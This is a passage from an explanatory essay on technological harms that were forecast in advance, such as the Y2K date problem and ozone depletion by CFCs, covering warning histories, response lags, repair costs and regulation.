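# Technological harms that were predicted in advance: which were prevented, which were ignored, and what this suggests for AI

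## What counts as a predicted harm and as a prevented one

A predicted technological harm is damage from a product, process or system that somebody forecast, in public or on paper, before most of it happened. The outcomes have varied widely. Programmers repaired most of the year 2000 computer problem before the date arrived. Governments halted the loss of the ozone layer, the band of gas high in the atmosphere that filters ultraviolet light. Leaded petrol and asbestos kept injuring people for decades after the first warnings, and researchers still dispute the warnings about social media. The reasons for these differences matter now because governments and companies have to decide which of the many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) to act on.

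A clear warning does not by itself determine how governments respond, as the histories of asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and spray-can gases, show. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos particles were jagged like broken glass under the microscope, and that they injured people who breathed them when they hung in the air of a room in any quantity. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a European Environment Agency collection of case histories, identifies her report as the first clear and credible warning about asbestos. The UK government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would break apart high in the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments agreed a treaty to limit the gases thirteen years later. Yet Deane had the better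 evidence of actual injury, since inspectors could already find the harm she described in a workshop, while Molina and Rowland argued from chemistry about a loss that nobody had yet observed.

### Explicit predictions

An explicit prediction is a dated statement, public or at least documented, that names a technology, a harm, and how the technology would cause it. The date guards against hindsight, because after a disaster many people believe they saw it coming. Requiring a named harm and cause excludes general unease about machines, which no later event could prove right or wrong. The definition also excludes most fiction, because a novelist can describe a catastrophe in detail without claiming that it will happen.

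The rule does not require the person who warns to have proof or to understand the whole mechanism. The harm may also have already begun, as it had in Deane's factories, provided that most of it still lies ahead.

A dated statement also helps because the word "known" is ambiguous. In the preface to *Late lessons*, the director of the European Environment Agency wrote of asbestos and CFCs that "in both cases we were taken by surprise". In the next paragraph he dated the first credible warnings to 1898 for asbestos and 1974 for CFCs. Both remarks can be true, because an inspector may know something that her government does not treat as knowledge. The agency wanted its contributors to judge past decisions by "the spirit of the times", which means asking what a reasonable official could have concluded from the statements on record at the time.

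Most serious warnings are also conditional. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) recount in *What would have happened to the ozone layer* that by 1979 scientists were predicting that the ozone layer would lose 15 to 18% of its ozone if CFCs added 5.5 to 7 parts per billion of chlorine to the stratosphere. Such a forecast is not wrong if the loss never happens because people stopped releasing CFCs.

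### Scoring the outcome

A harm counts as *prevented* if people averted most of it, as *reduced late* if they cut it only after large damage, and as *neglected* if they let it run for decades. It is *unresolved* if it is too early to say or the evidence is too disputed. The boundaries are blurred, and a prevented harm may still have done some damage. The ozone layer, for example, has not yet recovered. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives about 2066 as the expected date for ozone over the Antarctic to return to 1980 values.

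The *response lag* is the number of years between the first explicit prediction and the first binding measure that substantially cut the harm. A voluntary pledge does not end the lag, and neither does a law that leaves exposure unchanged.

Cholera in London is one example. In 1849 the physician John Snow published a pamphlet that traced the disease to contaminated water. This counts as an explicit prediction because it named a water supply, a disease and a route between them, even though Robert Koch didn't announce the microbe responsible until 35 years later. Most experts disagreed with Snow, and the Royal College of Physicians called his thesis "untenable". In late summer 1854, about 500 people died in one parish in ten days. Snow found that nearly all of the 83 early victims he investigated had drunk from the Broad Street pump, and on 7 September he recommended removing its handle. The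 authorities removed it the next day, when the outbreak was already declining. The response lag, from the pamphlet to the removal of the handle, is five years, and the outcome is "reduced late".

That score holds only for one pump. If the case is London's water as a whole, removing the handle did not substantially cut the harm, and the lag continues. The lag for CFCs also depends on how the case is defined. The American ban on their use in spray cans, which the agency dates to 1977, came three years after the warning, and the worldwide treaty came ten years after the ban. A response lag is therefore meaningful only for a specified place and harm.

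### Why a true warning may not be enough

An *externality* is a cost that falls on people other than those who make a decision and profit from it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across many people. Prevention, by contrast, imposes its costs early, on people who can object, and benefits people who may never learn that they were in danger.

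*Latency* is the time between exposure to a hazard and visible damage. It is hours for cholera and decades for asbestos. Long latency hides the hazard, and by the time the first victims fall ill, many more years of exposure have already taken place. The European Environment Agency wrote of "pipelines" of illness that no ban could then stop. In 2001 it repeated an estimate that past asbestos exposure would cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years.

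The *burden of proof* determines whether those who warn must show harm or those who profit must show safety. When harm takes a long time to appear, requiring proof of it in practice means waiting for the damage. Under the *precautionary principle*, serious and plausible harm can justify action before proof is complete. German scientists and policy-makers developed the principle in the 1970s while investigating why forests were dying, and it has since entered many treaties in versions of very different strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992 refers to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. The participants in the 1990 North Sea Conference went much further and promised action on persistent toxic substances even with no scientific evidence of a causal link. A report that a government "followed the precautionary principle" is therefore not very informative unless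 it specifies which version.

A *substitute* is another product or method that does the same job without the harm. It may take years to find out whether the substitute causes other harms. One case in *Late lessons* is MTBE, an additive that replaced lead in petrol and turned out to have its own hazards.

Finally, a *trigger event* is a visible incident or discovery that makes a known risk politically urgent. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by the research group AI Impacts, includes the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. A trigger event can have little to do with the risk it makes urgent. The same list includes "mad cow disease", a cattle illness that spread through feed and had nothing to do with genetic engineering. After it reached humans, opposition to genetically modified crops rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. Such events affect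 when governments act but are a poor guide to whether the action fits the danger.

### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, gives the best-known theory of why control comes late. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow (quoted on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, whole cities depended on driving.

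Read strictly, the dilemma implies that nobody can make explicit predictions in time. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes a more careful passage from the same book, which holds that people know too little about a young technology's harmful consequences "to warrant controlling its development". On this reading, somebody may well foresee the harm but lack enough evidence to satisfy the people with power to act. How much evidence is enough depends on the burden of proof, which societies choose.

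Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct, to keep several options open, and to favour many small units over a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling make the fair complaint that scholars cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with his remedies.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues instead that the dilemma is real but can often be overcome. A new technology can do harm through a familiar mechanism, as when a new engine emits smoke, which regulators already understand. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, but their operators have built precaution into equipment, training and routine. Control tends to be most difficult where scientists have only just identified the mechanism, or where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology. The argument is persuasive for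 ordinary pollution but fits the opening pair of cases badly. It implies that asbestos should have been easier to control than CFCs, because the danger of sharp dust in the lungs was fairly easy to understand in 1898, while the idea that spray-can gases destroy ozone was new in 1974.

### Evidence about a world that did not happen

Neglect is easier to show than prevention. Doctors can roughly count deaths from asbestos disease, but nobody can count the skin cancers that a much thinner ozone layer would have caused. Calling a harm "prevented" means claiming that it would have happened if nobody had acted. People can support that claim by modeling what would have happened without regulation, by comparing places that acted with places that did not, or by examining cases where the harm still occurred.

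Newman and colleagues built a model of this sort for the ozone layer. They simulated an atmosphere in which nobody ever regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and production grew by 3% a year from 1974. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980, and 67% by 2065. Sunburn-causing radiation in the northern mid-latitude summer more than doubled by 2060. The chemistry looks solid, since the model reproduced past observations well and a second, quite different model gave similar results. The assumptions about human behavior are more of a guess. Growth of 3% a year was modest compared with the 12 to 17% of the years before 1974, but it would still raise production to about fifteen times its starting level by 2065. The scenario also assumes that nobody acts for ninety years, even as the damage becomes obvious. A late response seems much more likely than none at all,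 so the 67% is a better measure of the danger than of the harm the treaty prevented.

Estimates of prevented harm are smaller but firmer when the imagined alternative is closer to what actually happened. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere. Its average extent was 9.6 million square miles. Paul Newman, who also led the simulation study, estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak. WMO (2026) reported that the previous year's hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Much of the difference between the two years was due to weather, so someone judging the treaty by a single year might have called it a triumph in 2025 or a failure in 2026.

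Researchers can judge whether action prevented a harm without using a model, by comparing places that acted with places that did not. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin used this comparison to argue that most of the spending on the year 2000 problem was wasted. He pointed to Italy, which repaired only critical systems and whose official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and to the many small firms and schools that had made no repairs. Italy and these organizations had few problems. American officials had suggested that small firms fixed their faults quickly and told nobody. Defenders of the repairs added that unprepared countries relied less on computers or had borrowed what the Americans had learned. Quiggin thought the claim about reliance on computers absurd for a country like Italy, and replied that borrowed knowledge could hardly help if safety required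 checking vast numbers of individual devices.

He is convincing about the devices but less so about software, because a company that did nothing could still have received a corrected program from a supplier whose other customers had insisted on one. The comparison is only as reliable as the assumption that the places that did nothing faced the same danger as the places that acted, and got no help from them. It can't be made for the ozone layer, because every country shares the same atmosphere.

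Failures that slip through a repair effort are good evidence that the predicted mechanism was real. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. Shortly after the date change, Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, listed some of the results: cash machines that refused service, an X-ray machine that broke down in Norway, and a video shop that charged a late fee of $91,250. That fee is a hundred years of charges at $2.50 a day, which is the mistake programmers had predicted. Such failures are much weaker evidence of how large the danger was. If repairers fixed the most important systems first, the remaining faults would be trivial whether the original danger was enormous or slight.

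### The preparedness paradox

The *preparedness paradox* is that successful prevention leaves no visible damage, so the warning later looks mistaken. In 2022, the American commentator Matt Walsh took the silence about the ozone hole and acid rain as a sign that neither had ever been worth worrying about, although people had spent years and a lot of money addressing both.

The paradox is easy to abuse because harm also fails to appear after a *false alarm*, a warning whose predicted harm would not have occurred even without preventive action. Quiggin noticed how this affected incentives before 2000. A manager who advised fixing faults only as they appeared would get little credit if all went well and much of the blame if it did not. One who advised full repairs ran almost no risk, since he could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. An uneventful outcome alone is therefore not evidence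 that prevention worked or that there was nothing to prevent, and either claim needs some of the evidence described above.

### Why these five cases

The year 2000 problem, the ozone layer, leaded petrol, asbestos and social media are useful to compare because each began with warnings that can be dated, and their outcomes differed. They also differ in ways that might explain those outcomes. The year 2000 problem had a fixed deadline, and the owners of faulty systems would themselves have suffered from a failure. In the ozone case, makers of CFCs could switch to substitutes. People who warned about leaded petrol had to prove that it was harmful, asbestos caused disease decades after exposure, and researchers have trouble measuring the harm from social media at all.

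These five cases are famous, however, so they are not a random sample of warnings. People remember warnings that came true, especially if somebody powerful ignored them, and forget most of the warnings that came to nothing. The European Environment Agency's own collection had the same problem. Every case in it was a "false negative", a hazard that authorities had once regarded as harmless. The editors also wanted examples of needless precaution and asked industry representatives to supply them, but none of the candidates, which included the year 2000 problem, struck both sides as strong enough to print. Five cases chosen for their interest can show how a mechanism works or disprove a theory that claims to cover all of them, but they cannot show how often a warning about a new technology turns out to be right.

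## The year 2000 problem, with a fixed date and owners who would bear the failure

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because programs stored years as two digits, which led to simple arithmetic errors. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) gives the example of calculating a person's age. In 1999, a program could subtract 50 from 99 and correctly find that someone born in 1950 was 49. In 2000, the same program would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. Some programs would keep working because they did not depend on the date. Others would pass the false age to other systems or stop working. Programmers could rarely tell in advance which would happen.

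Owners faced a fixed deadline and would have borne the damage themselves, which largely explains why they made the repairs and why they may have spent more than they needed to.

### Why programmers left out the century

Leaving the century out of dates saved money on storage. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999) reports that leasing a megabyte of disk storage in 1963 cost about $175 a month, or around $900 in 1999 prices. Writing 05/28/1999 as 052899 removes four of its ten characters, two of them for the century. If dates took up about 3% of all data, dropping the century saved roughly 1% of storage. Zarowin's *The Millenium Muddle* (1997), an article for American accountants, reports a larger estimate by two professors, who calculated that a typical organization had saved over $1 million per gigabyte in thirty years and could have paid for the repairs by investing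 the money. Few firms probably set the money aside for repairs, but the original choice was reasonable.

Two-digit years remained in use after storage became cheap. IBM designed its System/360 computers, launched in 1964, with room for four-digit years. Then Honeywell began selling a cheap machine that could run programs written for an older IBM model, and IBM hurried to give the System/360 the same ability. Customers went on using the old programs, which had two-digit years. *The Origin of the Year 2000 Date Problem* (Kingsford and Dunn, 1999) traces the practice further back, to the ordinary Western custom of writing years with two digits, which would help explain why it survived.

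Official standards made the two-digit year harder to change. NIST's *FIPS PUB 4, Calendar Date* (1968) set a six-digit date, with two digits for the year, for data that US federal agencies exchanged with one another, and encouraged them to use the same format internally. It allowed four-digit years where the information covered more than one century. *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange*, a draft of the equivalent industry standard published by American National Standards Committee X3 in January 1970, made two digits the rule and four the exception. The final version, ANSI X3.30-1971, specified four digits but let users shorten them to two. In 1988, the National Bureau of Standards' *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange* still let federal agencies leave out the century where a program could take it as implied.

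### The warnings

The best-known early warnings came from Robert Bemer, an American programmer who helped write COBOL, a language used in much business software. According to a timeline in Time, in 1960 he and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for four-digit years. The Independent reports that he also tried, without success, to have the US government declare 1970 "the year of the computer" to draw attention to the problem.

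Bemer was not always so insistent. His papers include a directive he drafted at General Electric in July 1970 to convert the company's date fields to the new standard order of year, month and day. He gave the storage format as YYMMDD, without a century, and did not mention the year 2000.

The next year he published *What's the Date?* (1971) in the Honeywell Computer Journal, which Loeb counts as the first published warning. Nearly all of the article is about the order of day, month and year, but in a note near the end Bemer advised "extreme caution" when shortening the year for mechanical processing. The note is not an explicit prediction, because he named no harm. He did name one in a 1979 article in the magazine Interface Age, where he wrote that if programmers dropped the first two digits, "the program may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000".

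Many other people had noticed the problem. In the early 1970s, computers at banks and insurers began to make errors in calculations that ran past the end of 1999. Zarowin writes that programmers understood the cause and mostly kept quiet. *The History and the Hype* (Taylor, 1999) describes how Peter de Jager, a young Canadian computer operator at IBM, told his manager in 1977 that a banking system would not work in 2000. The manager laughed and said it would not be a problem until de Jager was 45. Jerome and Marilyn Murray published a book about the problem, *Computers in Crisis*, in 1984.

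De Jager joked about the problem for years before he took it up seriously. In September 1993 he published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade magazine Computerworld. He predicted that repairs would cost billions of dollars and complained that his own profession was reluctant to start them. The New York Times called the article "the information-age equivalent of the midnight ride of Paul Revere", according to Wikipedia's *Year 2000 problem*. By 1995 he was giving more than 85 lectures a year.

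### Why two decades passed

Programmers expected their work to be obsolete long before 2000. A special committee of the US Senate, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), described a general belief that new hardware and software would remove the fault without repairs. The hardware did change, but programmers kept reusing old code because code that had run for years was more predictable than new code.

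The people who could have acted also had little to gain. A manager who paid for repairs in 1980 would have had to justify the cost, and the benefit would have come only after someone else had taken over his job. In *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, a 1985 discussion on the early internet forum Usenet, one programmer described a former employer's system that would confuse two kinds of record when the century changed. He had pointed this out to several colleagues, "who rightly were not concerned".

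He had a point, because waiting made repairs cheaper. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a UN-backed body, reported that in 1996 experts put the cost of repairing business software at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents. The delay also injured hardly anyone, since most of the faults had no effect until the date approached. By comparison, twenty more years of asbestos use meant that people kept breathing it in throughout that time. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) rated the year 2000 problem easy to address even by starting relatively late. That judgement was based on only about half an hour of research, but the outcome supports it.

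The new programs that repeated the fault are harder to excuse, and each one added to the repair bill. By the late 1980s, using four-digit years in a new program would have cost very little. In a comment on *Y2K*, Quiggin's retrospective 25 years after the event, a reader who started as a business programmer at that time recalled that developers had long known about the problem but still did nothing about it when they overhauled old systems or wrote new ones.

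### How the repair worked

Repair started with an inventory, which most organizations had never made. Owners had to list their programs and machines, then find every place where one of them handled a date. Old COBOL programs were often poorly documented, so finding the dates could mean reading the code line by line, and a single application might have hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines.

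Owners then ranked their systems by the damage a failure would do and postponed work on the less important ones. Many discovered duplicate systems that they could merge or scrap. The US government concentrated on the systems it considered mission critical. Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999) reported about two weeks before the deadline that nearly all of these systems were ready.

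Programmers then had two main ways to correct the dates. *Date expansion* means rewriting each year with four digits. It is a permanent fix, but every file that holds the date and every program that reads it must change. *Windowing* keeps the two digits and adds a rule for working out the century. With a pivot of 50, for example, a program reads 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999. In 2000, it correctly calculates that someone born in 1950 turns 50, but it reads a birth year of 1945 as 2045 and calculates an age of −45. Windowing is therefore safe only where all the dates fall within the same hundred years, and this rule would fail in 2050.

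A handbook from AITP SIG-Mainframe, a group of mainframe computer professionals, includes a cruder method called "time shifting", in which the machine runs on a false, earlier date. A shift of 28 years keeps weekdays and leap years aligned with the real calendar. Many organizations outside the United States simply set their clocks back as the deadline approached, so they still had to make a permanent repair afterwards.

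The next step was testing. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a guide that described testing individual programs first, then groups of programs, and finally whole chains of connected systems. The last stage was necessary because a repaired computer could still receive two-digit dates from another organization's system, such as a supplier's.

Organizations also wrote contingency plans in case the repairs failed. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), describes companies that switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty over the New Year so they could fix a fault before it caused others. The US disaster agency FEMA had about 800 employees working that night, and emergency managers were on duty in all fifty states.

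### What made owners act

A bank that miscalculated interest would lose money and customers, so its managers had a reason to fix the fault. They still needed some pushing to believe the warning. Banks received an advisory letter demanding compliance as early as 1996. The American accountants' institute published auditing guidance on the problem, and Zarowin warned that shareholders would probably sue companies and their accountants for failing to act in time.

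The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, reminded public companies that the rules against fraud covered what they told investors about the problem. The reminder worked slowly at first, and in March 1998 companies were still disclosing very little. Some left the subject out on the grounds that it posed no material threat to them. The SEC later took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness. Large customers also questioned their suppliers, because a manufacturer whose own software worked would still have to stop production if its parts did not arrive.

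Fear of lawsuits also discouraged companies from disclosing their faults, because anyone who later sued them could use the disclosures as evidence. Congress tried to address this with two laws. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 gave companies limited protection for good-faith statements about their readiness. The Y2K Act of July 1999 required plaintiffs to give notice and allow time for a repair before suing, and limited some damages.

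Political coordination came late. In February 1998 President Clinton issued an order that created a council on the problem, under John Koskinen, and made the heads of federal agencies responsible for their own systems. If that order counts as the first binding measure, the response lag from Bemer's 1979 article is 19 years. The figure fits this case rather badly, because private owners did most of the repairs and the order did not apply to them. The Senate set up its special committee that April. In December 1998 officials from more than 120 countries met at the United Nations, and two months later the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened with World Bank funding. The center had no power to order repairs, but it sent out bulletins about every ten days, organized regional meetings, and passed on what the first countries to test their equipment had learned.

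### What it cost

Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because they cover different things.

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government, forecast in 1997 | $3.8 billion | Zarowin |
| US federal government, 1996 to 2000 | $8.4 billion | Government Executive |
| United States, range of forecasts in early 1999 | $50 billion to $600 billion | Taylor |
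| United States, estimate after the event | $100 billion | Senate committee |
| World, forecasts by J. P. Morgan and the consultancy Gartner | $200 billion, or $600 billion at worst | Zarowin |
| World, private organizations only, after the event | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| World, upper estimate after the event | $500 billion | Quiggin |

The federal figures are probably the most reliable, since agencies had to report their spending. The world totals are much rougher. Quiggin doubted even the official figure of A$12 billion for Australia, because the federal government there put the cost of its own program at only A$544 million, despite working more systematically than most organizations. Some of the spending everywhere was on new equipment that firms would soon have needed anyway, so not all of it was a cost of the date problem.

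### What failed anyway

The Senate committee counted hundreds of reported faults in the first two months of 2000. Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, paid some bills late. Credit card companies charged some customers twice, a spy satellite system lost part of its capacity, and several places had problems with emergency telephone lines. The Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. Most organizations fixed their faults quickly, and none caused serious disruption.

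The worst known harm came from a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women when estimating their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The risk rises with the mother's age, so the error could make a high risk look low. Staff did not notice the fault until May 2000, after more than 150 women had received wrong results.

The full number of failures is unknown, because companies and governments had no reason to publicize them. The committee found that 32 countries, including Germany and Britain, had reported no incidents to the international center, even though reliable news services had described incidents in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people overseas "were simply embarrassed about their Y2K problems", according to Deseret News.

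### Whether the money was wasted

Besides his comparisons with Italy and with small firms, Quiggin had an argument he could make before the date arrived. Gartner expected about 35% of failures in 1999, when many organizations began their 2000 financial year, and the other 65% in 2000, or about twice as many. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin reasoned that the best forecast of such failures in 2000 was also zero.

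The forecast was right, but the reasoning has a gap. Many organizations had repaired their financial systems by 1999, so both sides should have expected those organizations to have a quiet year. The argument is stronger for the poorly prepared organizations that also began their new financial year without serious trouble, because they had done less repair work that could explain it.

The sceptics were right about the chips inside lifts, power stations and other machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of these chips to fail. By the end of 1999, according to the Senate committee, tests suggested a rate of 0.001%, two to three thousand times lower. Quiggin explains that changing the battery in such a device would often reset its date, so any machine that depended on the right date would already have broken down. The most frightening predictions, of nationwide power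 and water failures, relied heavily on these chips failing and were close to a false alarm.

Defenders of the repairs have answered the comparison between countries. The Senate committee thought outsiders had underestimated how much work the slower countries did in the last two months of 1999, and how far multinational companies had prepared the places where they operated. The International Y2K Cooperation Center argued that latecomers had better tools and did not need to repeat other people's tests, and that countries more dependent on computers naturally spent more.

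The center's figures only partly support that last claim. Its index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ran from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Having fewer computers cannot explain much of that gap, because the index already adjusts for it. The fall in repair costs is a better explanation. If the price per line of code dropped from a dollar or more to a few cents, a country that started late could do the same work for a fraction of the money.

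Quiggin noticed that this reply partly supports his point. He asked why Australia didn't also wait and borrow other people's results, if Italy could do so safely. One answer is that somebody had to build the tools and test the power stations first. That justifies early spending by some large organizations but not by everyone who spent early.

Faults that programmers found in testing are the most direct evidence that the repairs prevented failures. In a comment on Quiggin's retrospective, an engineer who had worked on software for medical laboratories wrote that his team found problems that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. Some samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so even a short failure could have done harm. This is only one person's recollection, but it describes a kind of system that should be repaired before it fails.

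Quiggin's alternative, fixing faults only as they appeared ("fix on failure"), seems to have worked for many small firms. Surveys before the date change found that over 70% of companies had already experienced some Y2K fault, and the public had noticed almost none of them. But the method requires somebody to notice the failure. In Sheffield the computer kept producing results that looked normal, so for months nobody saw any reason to fix it.

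The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin always made an exception for the few systems where a failure would be critical. In his retrospective, he agreed that for programmers in large organizations the problem was "a big deal" and the repair a success. His complaint came from his time on the board of a government body that mostly published reports, where the recommended precautions extended to checking the microwave ovens.

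Repairing the large systems that handled payments, benefits and medical records looks justified, but much of the checking of ordinary equipment and small offices does not. The harm therefore counts as prevented, although it was much smaller than the public feared. Nobody can say how much of the money was wasted, because no government seriously compared the costs with the benefits afterwards. Australia's official account of its effort, for example, was 17 pages long. The Senate committee and the international center both concluded that the work had been necessary, but they were judging a campaign they had helped to run. Quiggin may not have been neutral either, because he had been publishing sceptical articles since 1998.

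The incentives he described help explain the excess. The threat of legal action pushed hesitant managers to repair their systems, but also to pay for checks they did not need. An American jury could easily have understood the problem with two-digit dates, and would have had little sympathy for a company that knew about the fault and did not fix it.

### The next deadline, in 2038

Another date fault is due on 19 January 2038. Many computers that run Unix, or an operating system descended from it, record the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Older systems store this number in 32 bits, one of which holds the plus or minus sign, so it can't go above 2,147,483,647. They will reach that limit at 03:14:07 Universal Time that day. One second later the number will turn negative, and unrepaired computers will treat the date as December 1901.

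The standard fix is to store the number in 64 bits, which is enough for about 290 billion years. An easier one is to keep 32 bits but make the number unsigned, which postpones the problem until 2106 but leaves no way to record dates before 1970. An embedded-device programmer who commented on Quiggin's retrospective was already making such changes to his own 32-bit systems.

Much of the general repair is done. Most new computers use 64-bit time. Since 2020 the core of Linux, the most widely used descendant of Unix, has been able to run 32-bit machines past the deadline, and in 2025 Debian, a popular version of Linux, moved its editions for 32-bit ARM processors to 64-bit time. Individual programs and stored files can still contain the old format, so updating the operating system may not prevent every failure. Old industrial equipment is likely to be the hardest to fix, because owners keep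 it for decades and the manufacturer may no longer supply updates.

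## The ozone layer, with substitutes for the chemical and a treaty that tightened

The organizations that repaired date faults were mostly protecting themselves. Companies that made or used CFCs had no such reason to stop, because the ultraviolet light that their gases let through would fall on everybody, much of it decades later, so governments had to give them a reason. Replacing CFCs turned out to be fairly cheap, since manufacturers could make other chemicals for most of the same jobs. Governments acted through a treaty whose first limits were too weak to solve the problem, then tightened those limits several times.

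### The prediction of 1974

CFCs were themselves a substitute for refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer who had earlier put lead into petrol, developed them around 1928. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. By 1974 factories were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds. The British scientist James Lovelock had detected one of them in the air over the Atlantic, and wrote in 1973 that it posed no conceivable hazard.

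Molina and Rowland asked what eventually became of the gas. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air, and the sunlight that reaches the ground cannot break them apart, so they drift upwards over many years. In the stratosphere, the layer of air that contains most of the ozone, they meet stronger ultraviolet light, which splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then take part in two reactions:

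Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. Through this catalytic cycle, a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound, which explains how a trace gas could thin the whole ozone layer.

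Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, two American scientists, had worked out the same cycle independently of Molina and Rowland while studying exhaust from the planned Space Shuttle. The Shuttle was a small source of chlorine, but Molina and Rowland had found a very large one that was growing.

They also estimated that CFCs would survive in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so ozone loss would continue long after production stopped. If governments waited to act until they measured serious damage, decades more of it would follow.

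### What the theory missed

The forecasts changed as chemists measured the reactions more precisely. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 7%. It raised that estimate to more than 16% in 1979, then lowered it to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. An official who read the 1984 figure could reasonably have concluded that the danger was shrinking.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the springtime ozone layer above their station at Halley Bay had thinned by about a third since earlier decades. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as possible errors. Nobody had forecast such a loss. The 1974 theory implied a slow decline around the world, greatest about 40 kilometres up, but the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing much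 lower down and within a few weeks each spring.

The explanation involved clouds. Most chlorine in the stratosphere sits in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which hardly react with each other as gases. In the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, encloses air so cold that thin clouds form in it. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986 that the two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

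HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms, which destroy ozone. The second reaction of the 1974 cycle is slow at this height because free oxygen atoms are scarce. Instead, two molecules of chlorine monoxide join, and sunlight breaks up the pair and frees the chlorine again.

Molina and Rowland had therefore correctly identified CFCs, and the chlorine in them, as the threat, but they missed where the damage would be worst and so underestimated the danger. When critics cite gaps in a theory as a reason to wait, the missing part could as easily make the danger greater than predicted as smaller.

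The damage had also begun long before anybody looked for it. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) estimated when scientists with today's satellites could first have detected it. They ran a climate and chemistry model 16 times from slightly different starting conditions to separate the human effect from natural variation. If monitoring had begun in 1950, the loss would have been detectable in the tropical upper stratosphere by 1957 and across almost the whole upper stratosphere by 1974.

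Carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent in wide use by the 1930s, caused most of the early loss. It accounted for about 69% of the ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine that people had added by 1950, before CFCs became common. The model's natural variation in the upper stratosphere closely matches satellite measurements, but the finding is about a hypothetical world and doesn't show that anyone in 1957 was negligent. The usual method in the 1950s was to measure only the total ozone overhead. Even perfect instruments would not have detected the loss that way, because natural swings were at least twice as large, so observers would have needed a theory to know at which height to look.

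### Spray cans first, then a pause

Americans reacted quickly to the warning. About half of the CFCs they used went into spray cans for products such as deodorant and hairspray, and many shoppers switched to pumps, roll-ons or cans with other propellants. The manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Federal agencies proposed a ban on most uses of CFCs in sprays in 1977 and completed the rules in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden also restricted the sprays, while the European Community settled for a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols and a limit on production capacity.

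The producers resisted. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, argued that the theory lacked proof. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. The promise put the burden of proof on the critics and left open who would decide which evidence was reputable.

CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, because a pump or a different propellant worked as well and often cost less. Replacing them in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronic parts was harder. DuPont looked for replacement chemicals in the late 1970s, but the candidates it found would have cost several times as much as CFCs. No customer would pay that while CFCs remained legal. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it was considering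 a limit on all CFC production. The industry formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose it, and the new Reagan administration let the plan lapse. DuPont then largely stopped its search for substitutes.
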